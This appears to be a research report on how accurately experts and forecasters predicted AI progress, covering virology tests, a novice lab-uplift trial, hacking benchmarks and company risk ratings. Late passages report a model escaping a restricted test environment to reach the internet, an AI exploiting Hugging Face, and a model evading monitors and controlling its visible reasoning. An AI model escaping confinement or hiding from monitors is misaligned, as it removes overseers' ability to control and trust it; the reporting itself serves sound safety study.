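Pairwise agreement gives a rough score for each rule. It counts only pairs of tasks that the rule ranks differently, with half a point when AI has mastered neither task. The one-second rule scores 75%, the checking and data rule 68%, Moravec's paradox 65% and the simple difficulty rule 35%.

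These scores depend heavily on the verdict for driving, which is disputed and is one of only nine. If a service in part of one city doesn't count as mastery and driving moves to "not yet", the checking and data rule rises to 85% and Moravec's paradox to 80%, while the one-second rule falls from first place to third, at 46%. The difficulty rule comes last either way, so this small sample gives some reason to reject it but not to choose confidently among the others.

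The ratings are also debatable. Someone who knew less about the outcomes might have said that driving had plentiful data, since cars can record millions of miles of it. The checking-and-data rule also has the advantage of hindsight, because people proposed it in 2025, after AI had mastered most of these tasks.

### Why so many tasks fell together

All four rules treat tasks as separate problems, but AI has often mastered several at once. Alexander's judges thought that ChatGPT was the first system to meet five of the 32 milestones in Grace's survey, though OpenAI had not run a separate project for each.

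Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including essays, translations, program code, proofs and answers to questions. Predicting each of these well takes some of the skill needed to write it. For example, knowing both languages helps the model predict the next word of a translation. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, which lets people use all these skills through one program.

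In 2016, Ng could reasonably describe each task as having its own set of labelled examples. Training a system to tag photos did not help with speech recognition, so it made sense to forecast each task separately, as surveys did. Economists also assessed tasks separately. Epoch AI describes a method by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which raters scored each work activity on 23 points to judge how well it suited machine learning. Later progress in AI made some ratings of this kind out of date.

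Forecasts made one task at a time don't show how likely AI is to master several tasks together. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five tasks a 10% chance of success this year. If the tasks are unrelated, the chance of all five succeeding is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five depend entirely on the same breakthrough, it is 10%. A forecaster whose individual estimates are all sensible could therefore still be surprised when AI masters several tasks at once.

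Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. Many of these errors may come from a single mistake about language models, so it may be wrong to grade them as nine separate mistakes.

At least one early researcher grouped tasks by the method they would need. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might both require a new type of computer, in which groups of components would work together and no single component would have a simple job. That is a good description of a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI. But Shannon gave no date, and two years later he expected little from imitating nerve cells for a decade or two.

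In 1991 Moravec dismissed neural networks as one of the fads that had produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. Narayanan notes that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but that it took off only after they began running it on graphics chips.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) offers a reason why such changes are hard to foresee. It distinguishes "grind", or progress through steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People predict grind fairly well, but nobody knows how long an insight will take. Training one large model for many tasks took an insight, and much of the later improvement came from making models bigger. That may help explain why forecasters predicted benchmark results better in 2025 than in 2022.

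Some forecasters start from total computing power instead of judging each task separately. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who estimated the brain's computing power in 1999 and predicted human-level AI for 2029. This kind of forecast allows for the possibility that one method will improve AI at every task, but it gives a single date for all tasks, so it doesn't predict their order.

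### Does expertise help?

Armstrong and Sotala are best known for reporting that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. They examined 95 predictions made from 1950 onwards. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

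Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared experts with non-experts incorrectly because they misread a column in their spreadsheet. Grace (2016) pointed this out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument, so several people, including Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared as both experts and non-experts.

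Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the new figures:

| Group | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though some are small. People closest to the subject tended to give earlier dates. This could be because they knew more, or because optimists are more likely to choose the field, a bias that AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats as plausible. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the forecasts in a version of this collection came from three groups of people, some of whom knew each other well, so the forecasts are far from a random sample of expert opinion.

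Neither version of the study shows who was more accurate. A prediction of human-level AI can fail once its date passes, but nobody can confirm one until such a machine exists, so the 15 failures had to be predictions that were too early. The study also covers only the date of human-level AI, so it doesn't show whether experts can tell which tasks will come first.

Armstrong and Sotala discuss earlier research on expertise, which suggests that experts tend to do well when they make similar judgements repeatedly, can break a problem into parts and soon find out whether they were right. People predicting human-level AI get almost no feedback in a whole career, while those predicting benchmark scores can get it within months. Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts improved after he had watched the scores for a year.

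## Did experts foresee what AI could do in biology?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked biologists and superforecasters how much language models could do in virology. In one survey, the median respondent expected AI to match top virologists on a written test only after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025. In the other, respondents predicted how often beginners would succeed in a laboratory with AI's help, and their median forecast was about five times the actual rate. Governments and AI companies care about both results because they want to know how close AI is to helping someone make a biological weapon.

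### A written test that AI passed early

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well AI can solve problems that come up in the laboratory. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each of the test's 322 questions describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover things that competent laboratory workers know but that are hard to find on the web. In the usual format, the test-taker has to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, so guessing rarely works.

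Expert virologists found the test hard. They could use the internet and got questions from their own specialities, but they averaged only 22.1%. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* compares AI models with experts who answered the same questions:

| Model | Score | Share of virologists it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
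| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |

Scores have risen since. TakeOverBench lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, and SecureBio later tested an unreleased model that set a new record.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters, held some months before o3's result. Respondents considered thirteen abilities that language models might gain, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this after 2030, an error of at least five years. AI has probably also gained another of the abilities early, that of giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

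Respondents probably didn't know how good AI already was. SecureBio found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, could already beat the median expert. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 had made the same kind of mistake when they gave future dates for poker and simple programming. But the virology question was harder to answer, because the institute measured the teams only after the survey. Anyone who assumed a top team would get most questions right would naturally have expected AI to need years to catch up.

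The date mattered because respondents thought this ability would make a deadly epidemic more likely. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Experts also thought that precautions could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

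### Beginners in a real laboratory

A model can beat virologists on a test and still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. Their trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

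The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions for the experiments.

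The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Four people in the group with models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict these figures before the results were in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table also shows the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit.

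| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group overestimated how well the beginners would do, and so did the researchers who designed the trial. Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of experiments in social science.

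### Why did the virologists do worst?

The virologists' largest error was overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual share. Their median forecast for the group with AI models was only ten points higher, close to the superforecasters' gap of eight. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn, just as Moravec thought people overlook how difficult it is to see and move.

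Superforecasters did best here, but in the 2022 tournament they had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks even more than the experts had. They may expect less to happen than experts do, which would explain why they were more accurate about the trial and less accurate about benchmarks. Their lead in the trial could also be luck, because Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups. In more than 75% of resamples of the forecasts, however, superforecasters came out lowest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists.

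### How much can nine successes show?

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial had little statistical power to detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The median forecasts of 12% and 27% implied that the odds would be about 2.7 times as high, so the trial could well have missed an effect of that size.

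Nine successes are still enough to show that the forecasts of success were too high. If beginners with models had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer out of 77 succeeding would be less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about 1 in 300.

Forecasters also expected people with models to succeed 2.25 times as often as people without them. The observed ratio was 0.79, but this forecast is harder to judge because the margin of error, 0.24 to 2.62, includes it. The forecasters were probably wrong about how much difference AI would make, and clearly wrong about how many beginners would succeed with it.

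Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 69% of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without them. The group with models also did better at producing the virus (18% compared with 12%), but slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% compared with 18%). Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They combined results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had chosen in advance.

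### Why could a model beat virologists but not help beginners much?

Differences between models don't explain the contrast. Participants could use o3, which had beaten 94% of virologists on the written test, and GPT-5 once it came out near the end of the trial.

Much of the difficulty was physical. Participants had to handle equipment correctly and judge by eye whether cells were healthy, skills that people often learn by watching someone else. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

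Beginners also have trouble using a model well. Specialists write the virology test's questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in the trial had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more confident that models would have helped.

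The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to examine a planning step in the DNA task that a person or a model can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 participants in the group with models had got this step right. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the physical work seemed to be the main obstacle.

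The notebooks showed that many participants had ordered both the right and the wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. If better advice had given all 60 people who ordered materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better at the physical work. It still suggests that part of the problem was mistakes that better models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important errors and handle badly written questions much better.

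### Beginners at a computer

The results were very different when beginners did biology on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some were exam questions, and others were long programming or design problems that participants could spend up to 13 hours on. People with language models were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet (margin of error 2.6 to 6.9 times).

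The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, much the same ones as in Active Site's trial. They made a large difference when participants answered questions or wrote programs, but little measurable difference when participants had to produce something in a laboratory. The two groups of participants were not quite comparable, however, because some of those in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience testing language models or writing instructions for them.

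On four of the benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues could compare the beginners with experts who had the internet but no language model. Beginners with models did better on three. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which favoured the beginners. The comparison also rests on few people. Ten participants without a science background did most of the question-and-answer benchmarks, and another 47 who could program did the longer problems, usually one each.

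The models often scored higher on their own than the beginners using them did. The beginners must have ignored or changed some correct answers, or asked for help in ways that produced worse ones. This supports the view that beginners in the laboratory did not get everything the models could offer. It also means that a forecast of a model's test score is not a forecast of how well a person using that model will do, even on the same test.

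Trained biologists might get more help from AI than beginners do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In 2026 Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates on written plans. Those using its models averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, though even the best plans were not fully workable. No comparable trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory.

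### Did the results change estimates of the danger?

Active Site's trial made forecasters slightly less worried. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but 30 of them didn't change their estimates and nine raised them.

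The 15 people who had predicted the trial best were only a little less worried than the other forecasters. They put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18% beforehand and 0.10% afterwards. Knowing how beginners would do in a laboratory is only part of estimating that risk, which also depends on who would want to cause an outbreak and whether anybody would stop them.

The original 0.3% is odd given the earlier survey, in which the median expert said the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team on the virology test. AI had done this by April 2025, but the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still gave a median of 0.3%. The surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the answers don't necessarily contradict each other. Some forecasters may not have heard about o3's score. Others may have decided that passing the test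 meant less than the experts had assumed. The trial gave them some reason to think so, because a model that beat virologists on the test did not make beginners much more successful.

Nobody will be able to grade these risk estimates the way they could grade a predicted test score. Having no large outbreak in 2028 would be almost as likely if the risk were 1.5% as if it were 0.2%.

Forecasters also estimated what the risk would be if a new trial had a different result. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of beginners succeeded with models and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks.

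### What would newer models do?

Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts of a repeat trial. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of beginners with AI models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. No repeat with newer models appears to have come out by December 2026, so nobody can check the 2026 forecast.

The forecasters may have relied too heavily on the first trial. The middle half of their predictions for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a surprisingly close agreement. In a group of 77, one extra success raises the rate by 1.3 percentage points, and chance alone could easily have produced a rate from about 2% to 13%. The finding that newer models make fewer planning mistakes also suggests that a repeat would have a higher success rate. But the same people had expected far too much of the models in 2025, and better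 advice won't necessarily improve a beginner's manual skill.

Trials are slow compared with the pace at which companies release new models. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that companies released four new leading models while it was running. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. Developers can test a new model on written questions before they release it, so most evidence about the newest models comes from tests run on computers. For example, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of how much work OpenAI's newest model could do by itself in a simulated laboratory.

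### When has the ability "arrived"?

AI could outscore virologists on a written test by early 2025 at the latest, more than five years before forecasters expected it. Models from mid-2025 could already help beginners with biology on a computer, although nobody seems to have published forecasts of that result.

In mid-2025, there was no clear sign that beginners with AI could complete difficult laboratory work much more often than beginners without it, and forecasters had expected this too soon. As in the 2013 job ranking and the 2016 survey of AI researchers, experts expected success at mental work too late and at manual work too soon.

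No public trial has tested the most worrying meaning, that a person with AI could make a dangerous virus from start to finish. Active Site gave participants a laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and had them do the tasks separately instead of as one project. It also switched off the models' safety filters, which would block some requests from ordinary users. But those filters may not be much of an obstacle, since about 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

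## Did forecasters foresee AI's progress in hacking, persuasion and autonomy?

The biology surveys each covered one danger, so they don't show whether forecasters could predict which danger would come first. AI Digest's survey of predictions for 2025 covered four dangers. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for each danger by the end of 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's figures.

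| Danger | Rise in rating | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Rose |
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Rose |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Rose |

The median respondent correctly thought the ratings for autonomy and cybersecurity would probably rise, but wrongly thought the rating for weapons would not. The Brier score over these three questions is 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

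### What the ratings meant

OpenAI defined its four levels in December 2023 in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which calls the boundaries between them "speculative". Low meant that a model added little danger. The table summarises the other three.

| Danger | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster | Attacks well-protected systems without human help | Can break into any software, or invents and carries out new attacks given only a goal |
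| Weapons | Helps experts make a known weapon | Helps people with basic training make a weapon, or experts invent one | Helps anyone make a known weapon, or experts invent a highly dangerous one |
| Persuasion | As persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece | As persuasive as someone who can change a whole country's mind | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests |
| Autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions or clearly specified programming tasks | Does open-ended research that would help to improve AI | Survives and copies itself with little instruction, or does AI research alone |

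AI Digest asked about the rating a model would get before OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI planned to release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or below.

### Can a company's own rating settle a forecast?

A company that rates its own models chooses the tests, decides what the results mean and can change the definitions. OpenAI changed its definitions less than three months after the survey closed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the High and Critical levels, dropped the persuasion rating, and replaced autonomy with a category for AI's ability to improve itself.

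By then OpenAI had already raised two of the ratings. It had rated its model o3-mini Medium for autonomy and Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports, Medium for cybersecurity. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) expected to mark the weapons question as ambiguous because the definition had changed. Epoch AI later counted it as a rise because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original definition by helping people with only basic training.

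That verdict is debatable, because models from mid-2025 made no clear difference to how many beginners succeeded in Active Site's laboratory trial. The 30% forecast was too low as a prediction of the rating, but it may have been a reasonable estimate of the chance that models would have the ability itself. Excluding this question improves the respondents' Brier score from 0.26 to 0.14.

Incentives can distort ratings too. Some respondents expected OpenAI to keep its ratings down, because a High rating brings extra safeguards and scrutiny. A company could also gain from a high rating, because the rating advertises its model as powerful.

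Ratings also depend on how cautious a company is. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Four weeks later, it decided that Astra met the threshold. A company that acts as soon as it has doubts will record an earlier date for reaching a threshold than one that waits for proof, even if their models are equally capable.

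### The hacking benchmark

Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, avoids some of these problems. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and 25 hours, depending on the task. Respondents predicted that the best score at the end of 2025 would be 62%. It was 82%, the largest miss on any of the survey's percentage-scored benchmarks.

The survey materials caused part of the error. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, but US government testers had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

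A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Epoch AI found that some had not extended the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts attention from regulators and the press, but companies did publish them.

Staff at the AI Futures Project did better than most on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, according to the organization's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But they did worst on programming and machine-learning benchmarks, where they expected too much progress. They may have been right about hacking only because they expected fast progress everywhere.

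### What *AI 2027* predicted about hacking

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, set out the hacking predictions behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Dean expected the leading company's best model to score 80% on Cybench by December 2025 and 100% by December 2026. The first prediction was close to the actual 82%, but the figures are not fully comparable because Dean was predicting the score of an unreleased model with up to ten attempts at each task. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had scored nearly 100%, well before Dean's date for a perfect score.

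Dean also forecast AI's "hacking horizon", which is its 50% time horizon for hacking tasks, timed against a team of five top professionals. Dean expected it to grow from 10 minutes in December 2024 to 50 minutes a year later and five hours by December 2026. This thirtyfold growth means doubling about every 4.9 months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured a similar quantity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied. Dean's predicted pace was therefore very close to the measured one until early 2026 and probably too slow after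 that.

Only the growth rates are comparable, because AISI times individual experts instead of teams and requires AI to succeed 80% of the time. AISI has just six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can't show how much harder a task it could complete.

### A survey about computer worms

A computer worm is a harmful program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI estimate that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively. They argue that few people can launch such an attack because the hardest part requires very rare skill.

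They and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, do this hardest part. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. Respondents also thought that if the ability were widely available, the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple.

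Experts and superforecasters gave dates two years apart, but with only 17 to 21 people in each round of the survey, that gap could easily be due to chance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. They did not count the predicted ability as achieved, because Mythos was not publicly available without strong safeguards and they had not studied the model in depth.

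Settling the question would take a trial with real hackers, like Active Site's trial with beginners in biology. The gap between a model's test scores and the help it gives people may be smaller in hacking than in biology, because hacking needs no manual skill and the model can do much of it by itself.

Respondents assumed that anyone could download the model and run it without safeguards. AISI found that the best downloadable model in June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. At that lag, a downloadable model as good as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. It might still help fewer than a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, but a model that helps that many now seems likely to arrive before 2031.

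### Was Mythos overhyped?

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, to let them fix their software first. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many benchmarks and that its release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing a working exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw.

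Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the dispute came from comparisons with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also near saturation.

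The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the increase may have come from people searching harder. The security company AISLE reported that some small downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

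The developers of curl had already checked it with several other AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-tested one, but the result suggests that earlier models had already become good at finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks the main improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Both save people a great deal of checking.

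### From test networks to real attacks

An attacker has to do more than write an exploit, so AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps. Anthropic's previous best model completed 16 of them on average, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed the attack on a second network, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts.

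These networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. AISI warns that its results don't show how well AI would do against defended systems.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in laboratory tests on real software, the model compromised a widely used browser and an operating system through previously unknown flaws, without expert guidance. The browser took 41 hours in total and the operating system less than 12. An outside company, Irregular, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

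Criminals and spies have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89% more attacks by groups using AI in 2025 than in 2024. Most of these attacks relied on existing methods. After the Mythos announcement, CSIS concluded that autonomous attacks "remain largely aspirational".

Two cases show how far attackers had got with AI by early 2026. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of a spying operation, according to IAPS. A single attacker later used AI to break into nine Mexican government organisations and steal hundreds of millions of citizens' records. CSIS points out that the attacker still directed every stage.

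Attackers have also become quicker to use newly published flaws. The average delay before the first confirmed attack fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026, according to figures cited by IAPS. AI is probably one cause, but the figures don't measure its contribution.

### Persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, as The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* reports. In its framework from that December, OpenAI warned that a model could produce persuasive writing and conversation for almost nothing, when they normally take a lot of human effort. At the framework's High level, AI could change the result of elections, and at the Critical level it could help someone control a country.

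AI Digest's respondents put the chance of a High persuasion rating from OpenAI in 2025 at 40%, ten points above their figure for weapons. Nobody can score that forecast, because OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025. The company now rates only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It did not say which condition persuasion failed, but the last is a likely candidate, since propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it.

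OpenAI still restricts political campaigning with its products and investigates attempts to use them for influence operations, so dropping the category doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. But it removed the most regular source of evidence about that danger.

The 2023 framework counted tricking people into revealing information as persuasion, and CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on fraudulent emails written by AI as on traditional ones. Getting someone to click on a link is far easier than changing a country's politics, so the finding fits a Medium rating but is little evidence of whether AI would rate High.

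In 2023, Sam Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman at general intelligence. His prediction can't be graded until AI is superhuman at general intelligence. But since then AI has done research-level mathematics and broken into well-protected software, and there is no comparable evidence of superhuman persuasion.

### Autonomy

Forecasts of autonomy mostly concern AI that does AI research, because such a system could speed up its own improvement. *AI 2027* described companies starting to use "superhuman coders" in March 2027. These would do any programming task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

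The scenario's forecasters have since changed their dates twice. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* reports that by January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to late 2029 and Eli Lifland's to early 2032. In April both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, because METR's time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half and AI agents had impressed them in real programming work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had been more cautious from the start, moved its own date from 2032 to 2031.

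Nobody can grade the predictions for those dates yet. Dean also made shorter-term predictions that AI would make AI research 1.3 times as fast by December 2025 and twice as fast by December 2026. These are hard to check because nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra found and fixed 78% of 41 real faults that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days in the company's research experiments. That was below the level OpenAI associates with a High rating for self-improvement. Astra also beat its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't show Astra could design and run the training of a leading one.

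The forecasts gave AI little chance of becoming dangerous without supervision before 2027. Dean put the probability that the best model in December 2026 could copy itself out of its company's computers at below 1%. At a workshop in January 2025, security specialists estimated how long a hacking task an AI would have to manage before it could do this in a well-protected data centre. Their answers averaged about 300 days, but only about ten people answered.

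Models have already escaped weaker confinement. FutureSearch reports that when researchers told Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted test environment, it reached the internet and emailed one of them. In its August post, OpenAI also refers to an incident in which AI exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, and it tightened its controls on training and testing afterwards. The incident doesn't refute Dean's estimate, because breaking into another company is different from a model copying itself out of a data centre, but it makes CSIS's description of autonomous attacks look out of date within months.

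In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But when OpenAI's testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could sometimes get past the company's monitors, and it was better than its predecessor at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning.

### Which abilities reached the thresholds first?

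OpenAI's ratings allow a rough comparison of the order. The comparison uses biology and chemistry in place of the wider weapons category, because OpenAI narrowed that category in April 2025. It likewise uses self-improvement in place of autonomy.

| Ability | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Before the survey | July 2025 | Biology tests below the mark in September 2026 |
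| Hacking | Early 2025 | About February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Autonomy, later self-improvement | Early 2025 | Below the mark on one test in September 2026 | No rating found |
| Persuasion | Before the survey | No longer rated | No longer rated |

The July 2025 date is for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, and comes from Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The February 2026 date is less certain because it comes from a report by AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, that OpenAI first developed safeguards against High hacking ability for its programming model GPT-5.3 Codex.

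Among the rises that AI Digest asked about, respondents thought autonomy's rating was most likely to rise, then hacking's, then weapons', and the ratings rose in that order. But autonomy and hacking rose from Low to Medium, while weapons had to go from Medium to High. The forecast shows that people expected the easier steps to come first, which is much less useful than knowing which danger would become serious first.

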